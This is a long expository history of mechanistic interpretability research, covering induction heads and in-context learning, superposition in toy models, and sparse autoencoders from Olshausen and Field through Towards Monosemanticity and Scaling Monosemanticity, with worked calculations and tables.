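Suppose the text so far is A B C A, preceded by a special start token. An induction head should predict B, because B followed A last time.

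In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the earlier token into an empty part of the stream. The stream at B now records that the current token is B and the previous token was A.

In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the records of previous tokens. For example, a match might score 5 and anything else 0.

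| Token | Recorded previous token | Score against current token A | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | start | 0 | 0.7% |
| A | start | 0 | 0.7% |
| B | A | 5 | 97.4% |
| C | B | 0 | 0.7% |
| A (current) | C | 0 | 0.7% |

Nearly all the attention goes to B. The OV circuit then copies B, raising its logit. If the text continues with B, the same steps next predict C, so the head can reproduce a long passage one token at a time.

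The matrices show why this takes two layers. Write e(A) for the starting vector of token A, and W_prev for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. The stream at B is e(B) + W_prev e(A), so its score against the current A is

e(A)ᵀ W_QK e(B) + e(A)ᵀ W_QK W_prev e(A)

A one-layer model has only the first term, which compares A with B and cannot depend on what came before B. The second term compares A with the token before B, and for an induction head it should be large whenever those two tokens are the same. The later paper *What One Cannot, Two Can* cites a proof that one layer can do a version of the induction task only if it is exponentially large, while two layers can do it efficiently.

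Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. The eigenvalues of these heads also indicated matching in the QK circuit and copying in the OV circuit, as the theory required.

Olah later reported a bug in the software that had measured how strongly the heads influence each other. The corrected figure showed that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism was still correct, but the real circuit was more complex than the example above.

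### The case for induction heads in large models

Language models get better at prediction as a text goes on, and they can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Both abilities are called in-context learning, since the weights do not change. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models.

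"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) measured in-context learning by comparing the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so lower is better. The paper defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raises that token's logit.

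The study covered 34 transformers. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and the "full-scale" ones had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues made six arguments and rated how strongly each supported the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
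| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
| The same heads also do more abstract tasks | Not rated | Not rated | Plausible |
| The known mechanism should produce in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | Not rated | Not rated |
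| Large models resemble small ones on every measurement | Not applicable | Not applicable | By analogy |

The argument from timing is based on an abrupt change early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before the change, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 lower than at the 50th. Afterwards, the loss was about 0.4 lower, so the probability of the correct token was typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models did not form induction heads, and their loss curves had no such bump.

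After the transition, a model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book changed in two ways that an induction head would produce. The model was much better at completing "The Durs" with "leys", which had already appeared several times. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Induction heads could form at the same time as in-context learning improves because a third change causes both. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models might be learning at this point in training to combine layers in general, which would allow many other mechanisms besides induction heads. They also had only about 15 training snapshots for each of the largest models, so a coincidence in timing was less surprising there.

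To go beyond timing, they altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the previous position:

new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Training determines a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. The change gives a single layer the shifted keys that normally require a previous-token head. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. These results are good evidence that shifted keys are enough to produce the jump, but a large model could also use other mechanisms.

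The strongest evidence came from ablation, or removing part of a network and measuring what changes. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. The team ran more than 50,000 ablations, but only on smaller models and not the full-scale ones, because the computation required grows faster than model size. Results are also harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, since removing a head can disrupt neurons that are merely tuned to its usual output.

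For large models, the most interesting evidence came from a few heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. One passed the test on random tokens and helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence that was to be translated next. Another worked on lists where, for example, a month and an animal had the label 0 and a color and a fruit had the label 3. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct category. Such heads seem to match on meaning rather than exact tokens, which would let the same mechanism do much more than copy. But these are hand-picked examples, and the team could not reverse engineer them.

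### Later tests

Other researchers soon confirmed the mechanism in small models. In comments published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing attention scores in a two-layer model with simple handwritten rules. An exact "attend to the previous token" rule recovered 99% of the loss that removing the previous-token head would have caused. A rule for the induction head recovered about 65%, and allowing it to match two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained. The method resembles the handwritten curve circuit, with the advantage that the handwritten part ran inside the trained model.

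Induction heads are also some of the best evidence that different networks develop the same parts. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports them in all eight small open models it examined. The best head in each scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on the attention test, where a random head would score about 0.01. The test measures behavior, though, and the same behavior can come from different circuits. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another mechanism in GPT-2. In that mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position, and the induction head moves one place forward from it.

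*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes the same abrupt change in a simpler setting, where transformers are trained on sequences in which each symbol's probability depends only on the one before. The models first gave every symbol equal probability, then based their predictions on how often each had appeared, and then rapidly switched to using which symbols had followed which.

Several studies have removed induction heads from larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*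 (2025) found that removing more than three induction heads effectively stopped a model from detecting the target patterns, although the model could partly compensate on tasks that involved repeated meanings. These results extend the causal evidence beyond the models studied in 2022, but mostly on tasks that closely resemble the behavior that defines induction heads.

It is also unclear how much of the copying comes from attention. *Reading Without a Reader* removed the top induction head from its smallest model, which lowered a measure of copying by 1.41. Removing the adjacent MLP layer lowered the same measure by 2.16.

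The most serious challenge concerns learning from examples. A prompt might list France and Paris, then Japan and Tokyo, then Peru. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traced this ability to heads whose combined output represents the task, in this case naming the capital. Adding that output to the model's activations on another prompt can make the model do the task without useful examples. Some of these heads attend to the answers in the examples, as an induction head might, but do not behave like induction heads on random tokens.

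Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

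Few heads ranked in the top 2% as both induction heads and function-vector heads, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. Earlier ablations of induction heads could therefore have removed some function-vector heads by accident. Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this harmed performance on tasks with ten examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping induction heads seriously harmed performance, and the gap between the two ablations grew with model size.

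The results were different on the 2022 measure, the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had been open about their choice of measure and had distinguished it from learning tasks from examples. Many later readers did not make this distinction and took induction heads to be the main explanation of both.

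Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in 3-billion-parameter models. When they removed 9% of the heads in their ordinary model, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount at most positions, while the increase from removing induction heads grew as the text went on. The 2022 measure subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so an increase that is similar at both mostly cancels out. Even late in the text, removing function-vector heads raised the ordinary model's loss more than removing induction heads did. This makes it doubtful that induction heads account for most of what a large model gains from context.

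Induction heads may still matter for how in-context learning develops. In Yin and Steinhardt's models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Perhaps induction is a simpler skill that helps a model learn the more general one. Yin and Steinhardt did not test this directly, for instance by blocking induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still formed.

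### From organism to compiled program

"Zoom In" had compared circuits research mainly to the study of cells. Elhage and colleagues instead opened by comparing it to turning a compiled program (the form a computer runs) back into readable source code, a comparison Olah had already used in 2020. The comparison suited the results. Elhage told Quanta Magazine (2022) that an induction head looked more like "implementing an algorithm" than memorizing.

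Olah's June 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a neural network to a compiled computer program in detail. The network's parameters correspond to the program, and its architecture to the processor that runs it. Its activations correspond to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. Olah credits Chelsea Voss and others from the vision work with the idea that weights are like instructions and activations like variables.

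Olah used the comparison to answer the objection that no one could understand a network by checking every possible input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers also has too many possible inputs to check (2¹²⁸), but a programmer can understand it by reading a few lines of code. A network's parameters are likewise a finite description of what it does on every input, though people would first have to learn to read them.

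Programming gave the team a standard for a good explanation, which was to find the algorithm, and some vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues wrote about heads that do "memory management" and about "pointer arithmetic" with positions. This does not mean that the team borrowed the methods of software reverse engineering. In the 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah admitted that he knew little about reverse engineering normal software, as he had earlier admitted about neuroscience.

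The analysis relied mostly on linear algebra. The QK and OV matrices, the expansion into separate terms and the eigenvalue test are all standard mathematics, and using them requires no knowledge of compiled programs. Most of this mathematics had also been applied to transformers before. Elhage and colleagues noted that Dong and others had already derived the same expansion into paths while studying what transformers can express. The contribution of Elhage and colleagues was to use it to explain trained models.

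Biology became more relevant in models with many layers and MLPs, where Olsson and colleagues could no longer derive the behavior from the weights. They built an indirect case instead, and compared it to the work of a neuroscientist who follows a brain's development, studies patients with injuries and perturbs brain function in animals. Their experiments fit that description fairly well, but machine-learning researchers also routinely track training and remove parts of networks. Nothing in the paper shows that a neuroscientist changed an experiment, as Wandell had for the vision work.

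The same paper addresses a worry from agent theory. Some safety researchers feared that in-context learning might come from a learned optimizer, a network that itself searches for ways to serve an internal goal. Olsson and colleagues reported no evidence of one and pointed out that induction heads were the main mechanism for in-context learning in small models. This is reassuring only about small models. The worry played no visible part in how they found or analyzed the heads.

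Comparing networks with programs also made the remaining problem easier to describe. A line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. In attention-only models, the team could avoid this by expressing everything in terms of input and output tokens, whose meanings it already knew. This doesn't work for MLP layers, and many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah concluded that finding a network's variables was arguably the field's central task.

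## 2020 to 2024: superposition and sparse autoencoders

Olah's concern about finding a network's variables went back to InceptionV1, where two findings had suggested that single neurons are often the wrong variables and that a network might store more features than it has neurons. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers developed this idea from a remark about car and dog features into a mathematical model, and then into a method for extracting millions of features from a commercial language model.

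### Cats, cars and dogs

In 2020, Olah and colleagues described a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Its feature visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so they rejected the explanation that the neuron detects some subtle property shared by cat faces and car fronts, such as two bright spots above a horizontal bar. They called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major challenge for circuits research. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections, and researchers can't consider any of them separately.

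The other finding was about the car detector in layer mixed4c, which combines windows and wheels. In the next layer, its signal spreads over several neurons that mainly seem to detect other things, especially dogs, rather than going to another clean car detector. Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again, so difficulty telling them apart could not explain the mixture. They named this superposition and supposed that it saves neurons for more important tasks.

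A later layer can undo the mixture as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place. Suppose each feature activates two out of four neurons. There are six possible pairs, so four neurons can represent six features. If only neurons 1 and 2 are active, the feature assigned to that pair must be present. If all four are active, the input could contain, for example, the features for 1–2 and 3–4 or those for 1–3 and 2–4, and the later layer can't separate these cases.

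The car circuit was better evidence for superposition than polysemantic neurons were, since a neuron may respond to several things for other reasons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* treats superposition as one explanation of polysemantic neurons, not another name for them. Cammarata, a coauthor of the 2020 essay, argued in 2026 that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

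### A network with known features

Nobody has a full list of the features in InceptionV1, so nobody can compare the number of features with the number of neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n numbers into a smaller number m and then tries to rebuild the original list:

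h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The network uses the transpose of W to read the features back out. If feature i is active with value xᵢ, it adds xᵢ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ) to the output for another feature j. The dot product is zero when the two directions are at right angles. Otherwise, feature i interferes with the output for feature j.

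Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by importance:

L = Σ over inputs, Σ over features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ represents how much feature i matters to the task. A floppy-ear detector is very useful to a network that classifies dog breeds, while another feature might improve its predictions only slightly.

Without the ReLU, the best such a network can do is to give each of the m most important features its own dimension and ignore the rest. Elhage and colleagues explained this by adapting an earlier result on linear networks, in which the loss behaves like

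Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ over pairs i ≠ j of Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls when the network represents more features. The second rises when their directions overlap, and in a linear network it always rises enough that storing extra features doesn't help. But the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so if only one feature is active, negative interference with the others adds no error.

The number of features a network stores depends on how sparse they are, meaning how often they are zero. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

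### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one stored number. Let the weights be +1 and −1 and the offset b be zero. The network stores x₁ − x₂, and its outputs are

x′₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),  x′₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, the possible inputs occur this often:

| Active features | Example input | Stored number | Output | Frequency |
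|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 90.25% |
| First only | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0 | 4.75% |
| Second only | 0, 0.3 | −0.3 | 0, 0.3 | 4.75% |
| Both | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25% |

The network recovers the input exactly unless both features are active, which happens once in 400 inputs. When both are active, the output is too low for the stronger feature and zero for the weaker one. Two equally strong features cancel completely, so an input of (0.6, 0.6) produces the same output as (0, 0).

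The alternative is to reserve the number for the first feature, with weights 1 and 0. That network is wrong whenever the second feature is active, which happens once in 20 inputs. If each feature is active with probability p and has importance 1, the average loss is p/3 without superposition and p²/3 with it. At p = 0.05 these are about 0.0167 and 0.0008, a 20-fold difference. At p = 1 they are equal, so superposition brings no benefit when features are always active.

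Importance matters too. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, superposition beats reserving the number for either feature as long as

p/(2 − p) < I < (2 − p)/p

For p = 0.05, that means any importance between 1/39 and 39. For p = 0.5, the range shrinks to between 1/3 and 3, and at p = 1 it disappears. At the edge of the range, the best weights jump from one solution to another. Elhage and colleagues saw similar jumps when they trained networks with different values of sparsity and importance, and called them a phase change.

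The comparison covers only three choices of weights. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case exactly, leaving out the offset, and found a fourth solution. When both features are common and important, the best weights can be nearly equal, at about 0.71 each, so the network confuses the two features. McGrath also found that one of the transitions is gradual. His comment appears with the paper, alongside replications of its main results by researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI.

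### Pentagons, tetrahedra and absolute values

In larger toy networks, the stored directions formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what share of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. If two features have opposite directions of length 1, each has a share of 1/(1 + 1) = ½. They expected a smooth spread of values as they varied the sparsity, but the shares clustered at a few fractions.

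| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | ¾ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | ⅔ |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | ⅖ |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | ⅜ |

The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel one another. In a pentagon, neighboring directions are 72° apart, so an active feature adds about 0.31 of its value to each neighbor's output. The network removes part of this positive interference with a slightly negative offset, and lengthens the directions to compensate. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance it was partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

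"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested whether networks can compute with features in superposition, rather than only store them, by training networks to output absolute values. A network can do this with two neurons per feature, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). With 100 sufficiently sparse features and 40 neurons, a network computed useful approximations for more features than it had neurons. Based on this result, the paper suggests that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks".

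The evidence for the last step was indirect. The toy model implies that rarer features should lead to more superposition. InceptionV1's later layers detect rarer features, since fewer positions in a photograph contain a floppy ear than an edge, and a larger fraction of the neurons in those layers are polysemantic. This fits the theory, but the researchers knew it before they built the model. They described the hypothesis as true in certain toy models and thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Researchers still use the toy model as a test case because its correct answer is known. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used it to check a method that decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations.

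### What *Toy Models* cited

The original and revised texts give slightly different accounts of where the idea of superposition came from. In the original, from September 2022, Elhage and colleagues traced it to polysemantic neurons, for which superposition had seemed one of the most plausible explanations. This suggests that the team arrived at the idea mainly by trying to explain neurons from its own research. The revised version starts with earlier work on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Arora and others had suggested that the embedding of a word with several senses is a sum of vectors for the separate senses. Gabriel Goh, who later worked on the vision circuits, had extended this to other kinds of vectors.

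Both versions cite older, related ideas. One is distributed representation, a term in neuroscience and machine learning for a pattern spread over many neurons. Elhage and colleagues found the term ambiguous and explained why with an example from the neuroscience literature, in which four shapes and four colors combine to make 16 items. A local code has a separate neuron for each item, such as a red triangle. One distributed code has four shape neurons and four color neurons. Another gives each item its own on–off pattern over four neurons, which allows 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Only the second distributed code is related to superposition. The first describes each item as a combination of independent features, which is useful but doesn't represent more features than there are neurons.

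They also noted that their theory differs from the neuroscience they had read because it depends heavily on how often features occur together, whereas the densest distributed codes make most sense if only one item is present at a time.

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, provided more than a comparison. It studies when one can recover a long list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them. In general this is impossible, but it often works if most of the numbers are zero. For a list of length n with at most k nonzero entries, the number of sums must be at least

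m ≥ c · k · log(n/k)

for some constant c. If each feature is active with probability p, then k is about pn, and the condition becomes m ≥ c · n · p · log(1/p). The number of features that fit is therefore proportional to the number of dimensions, with a multiplier that grows as features become rarer. Lowering p from 5% to 0.1% raises the limit about 22-fold.

Elhage and colleagues proved a version of this limit for their toy model, under some technical conditions. Their proof relies on a theorem borrowed from another field, which limits superposition but doesn't show that it occurs. In the acknowledgments, they thank Alex Dimakis, Piotr Indyk and Dan Yamins for advice on how the results might connect to these researchers' fields, so some of the links with other fields came after the experiments.

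The influence of neuroscience is clearest in the assumption that features are sparse. The original text supports this assumption by citing a 1997 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, particularly its section "Why Sparseness?". It also calls finding features in a trained network "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem". Only the revised version has a section reviewing sparse coding, and its acknowledgments thank Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing out related work that the team had missed.

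### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

In 1996 Olshausen and Field asked why simple cells in the visual cortex respond to small oriented bars and edges. They proposed that the cells describe natural scenes with as few active neurons as possible. To test this, they looked for a set of small patterns, or basis functions, that could be added together to rebuild patches of photographs. For each patch, the quantity to minimize was

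E = Σ over pixels of [I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

I is the patch, φᵢ is a basis function, and aᵢ is the amount of φᵢ in the patch. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt patch, and the second penalizes using many basis functions at once. Olshausen and Field tried several choices for the function S, including |x| and log(1 + x²), with σ as a fixed scale. The learned basis functions were small, oriented bars and edges, much like those that simple cells respond to most strongly. The 1997 paper extended the method to an overcomplete set, which has more basis functions than the patches have dimensions.

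A sparse autoencoder does nearly the same thing to a network's activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, rebuilt an activation vector x as

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ,  with f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

and trained the autoencoder to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

Each dᵢ is a feature's direction, and fᵢ is that feature's activation. Wₑ and bₑ are the encoder's weights and offsets, and the other offset, b, appears at both the input and the output.

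| Part of the objective | Olshausen and Field | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Data to rebuild | Patch of a photograph, I | Activation vector of a network, x |
| Dictionary | Basis functions φᵢ | Feature directions dᵢ, of length 1 |
| Amounts | aᵢ, positive or negative | fᵢ, never negative |
| How to find the amounts | A separate optimization for each patch | One pass through the encoder |
| Error term | Squared difference | Squared difference |
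| Sparsity term | S(aᵢ/σ), several choices | \|fᵢ\| |

Suppose two neurons in a layer often both have activation 1. A dictionary with one direction per neuron reconstructs the resulting vector with two features of activation 1, at a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary also has a direction halfway between the neurons, one feature of activation 1.41 is enough, and the penalty is 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors a direction for any combination that occurs often, even if the dictionary already has as many directions as the layer has neurons.

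Sparse autoencoders use almost the same objective as Olshausen and Field's model, but for a different purpose. In that model, the amounts aᵢ represented the activity of biological neurons, and the code was sparse because few of them were active. In a sparse autoencoder, the neurons' activity is the data, and the amounts represent features hidden in it. Elhage and colleagues pointed out this reversal in their revised text.

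The encoder is the main technical change. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic sparse coding methods before choosing it. They needed a method that could process billions of examples, and they worried that the classic methods might be too powerful. Finding the sparsest description exactly is an extremely hard computational problem, which a network's next layer does not solve, so a strong algorithm could find features that the network cannot use. An encoder with a single layer and a ReLU is about as powerful as the layers it is meant to explain.

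Some of the credit belongs to Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture. Following up on *Toy Models*, they showed that a sparse autoencoder recovered almost exactly the features they had put into artificial data. Their first results on a small language model were inconclusive. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that Sharkey's group focused on the method when it was only one of several approaches Anthropic was exploring.

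### Trenton Bricken's doctorate

Trenton Bricken, the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, came to the work from a doctoral program in systems biology at Harvard. Bricken's thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), has four chapters, the last of which is the monosemanticity paper. The first connects attention in transformers with a model of human memory that maps well onto the cerebellum. The second uses ideas from the cerebellum to help networks learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The third shows that adding noise during training makes a network's activity sparse, and that networks trained this way on images develop receptive fields like those in biological vision.

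Bricken was also a visiting researcher at the Redwood institute in Berkeley, and thanks Olshausen as a collaborator. In the introduction to a thesis, Bricken writes that the method for decoding superposition "builds directly on" research into how the brain represents images. Few people connect the two fields so closely. But Bricken wrote the thesis almost a year and a half after the paper, and it presents sparsity as common to brains and AI, which is a reason to emphasize the link. The citations in the 2022 and 2023 papers are better evidence, and they are consistent with the thesis.

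It is harder to judge how much depended on neuroscience. By 2022 sparse coding had long been a standard tool in computer science, under the name dictionary learning, and other researchers had already applied it to word embeddings and transformers. The team could have found the method there without reading any neuroscience. But Olshausen and Field's study was among the early work in that literature, and the interpretability papers cite it as their reason to expect sparse features. So the team did borrow from neuroscience, even if partly through machine learning. Bricken expects interpretability to influence neuroscience too, and mentions new collaborations to try sparse autoencoders on brain recordings.

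### *Towards Monosemanticity*

Elhage and colleagues had suggested dealing with superposition by finding the hidden features after training, building networks without superposition, or combining the two approaches. Anthropic tried for some time to build such networks, then gave up. Its researchers trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several things.

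A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model must predict which of four equally likely tokens, A, B, C or D, comes next, and the input reveals the answer. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A perfectly but must guess among the other three, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, and therefore polysemantic, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. This result also weakens the argument that polysemantic neurons imply superposition, because the neuron here is polysemantic without any superposition.

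Bricken and colleagues therefore returned to finding features after training. They chose a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion of the MLP layer's activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 features.

One of those features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron matches the feature, and the one that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at a high value made the model produce Arabic script after a list of numbers. The researchers also checked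 how much of the feature's total activation came from Arabic text, using a plot that Cammarata and colleagues had introduced for curve detectors.

They admitted that they had picked this feature because it was easy to test. To judge ordinary features, they scored interpretability in three ways.

- Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rating depended on how consistently an explanation fitted both the text that activated each one and its effect on the output. The samples came from the whole range of activation, since many polysemantic neurons look clean at their highest activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.
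- The language model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.
- Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens a feature makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

Features did better than neurons on all three tests, though the human scores came from a single rater who was also an author. The tests don't measure how much of the layer the features explain, so Bricken and colleagues estimated it by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The model kept 79% of the benefit the layer normally provides, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary. The researchers warned against reading much into these percentages, because the last few percent may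 depend on a very large number of rare features.

Larger dictionaries also raised doubts about what counts as one feature. The dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, but the dictionary of 4,096 had three, one of which responded mainly to digits. One larger dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. If features keep splitting, there may be no correct number of them to find. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the toy model had missed something important, because its features spread out evenly, while related features in the real model clustered in similar directions.

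### *Scaling Monosemanticity*

A transformer with 512 neurons is too small to be a very useful language model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on one that people used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

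The best-known feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features respond both to examples of a concept and to abstract discussion of it. A feature for backdoors in computer code (hidden ways into a program) is also active on pictures of devices with hidden cameras.

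*Scaling Monosemanticity* scored interpretability by proposing an explanation for a feature and having another model, Claude 3 Opus, compare it with passages on which the feature was active. A score of 0 meant that the explanation was irrelevant to the passage, and 3 meant that it clearly matched the highlighted words. For the features examined closely, strong activations mostly scored 3, and weak ones were less consistent. As in *Towards Monosemanticity*, features also did better than neurons in an automated test on a random sample.

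The dictionaries were far from complete. About 65% of the features in the largest one were dead, meaning they were never active on a large sample of text. The model could name all of London's boroughs when asked, but only about 60% of the boroughs had their own feature. Finding the missing features might take a much larger dictionary and more computing power than it took to train the model. The study showed that a large model contains many interpretable directions, but it left open whether they help with practical tasks. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported discouraging results on using such directions for practical tasks.

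### Back to InceptionV1

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find extra curve detectors and to split some polysemantic neurons into features that were easier to interpret.

The curve detectors were a good test of the method because the researchers knew beforehand which orientations were missing. They could predict a detector at an orientation between two known ones and check for it with the same drawings and tuning curves as before. The result shows that looking at neurons one at a time misses some features. It is weaker evidence for superposition in the strict sense, which requires more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that every neuron can take part in every feature without superposition, as long as the features' directions are at right angles. The features would then be hard to see in single neurons even though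 there were enough dimensions for all of them.

### Features in random networks

A sparse autoencoder always produces a dictionary of features, even for a network that has learned nothing. To control for this, Bricken and colleagues in 2023 shuffled the weights within each matrix of their transformer and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled network. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text, and the researchers found no explanations for them that made much sense. They concluded that training had created a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

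In 2025, Thomas Heap and coauthors repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used automated scores instead of their own judgment and found that features from random transformers often scored about as well as those from trained ones.

The two results can be reconciled, because even a random transformer gives each token its own vector, and the random layers above partly preserve it. An autoencoder can then recover features such as "the current token is *file*", which are easy to explain and predict. Automated scoring rates them as highly as features for something the model had to learn. Bricken and colleagues had noticed these simple features, but a person reading through the list would not be very impressed by them.

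A high interpretability score is thus poor evidence that a feature is part of what a network has learned. Tests of a feature's effects are more convincing. The autoencoder in *Towards Monosemanticity* used only the MLP layer's activations, without information about how the rest of the model used them. If a feature that responds to Arabic script also makes the model more likely to predict Arabic characters, the match can't come from the text alone, and there is no reason to expect it in a network with shuffled weights.

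## The dispute over the evidence for superposition

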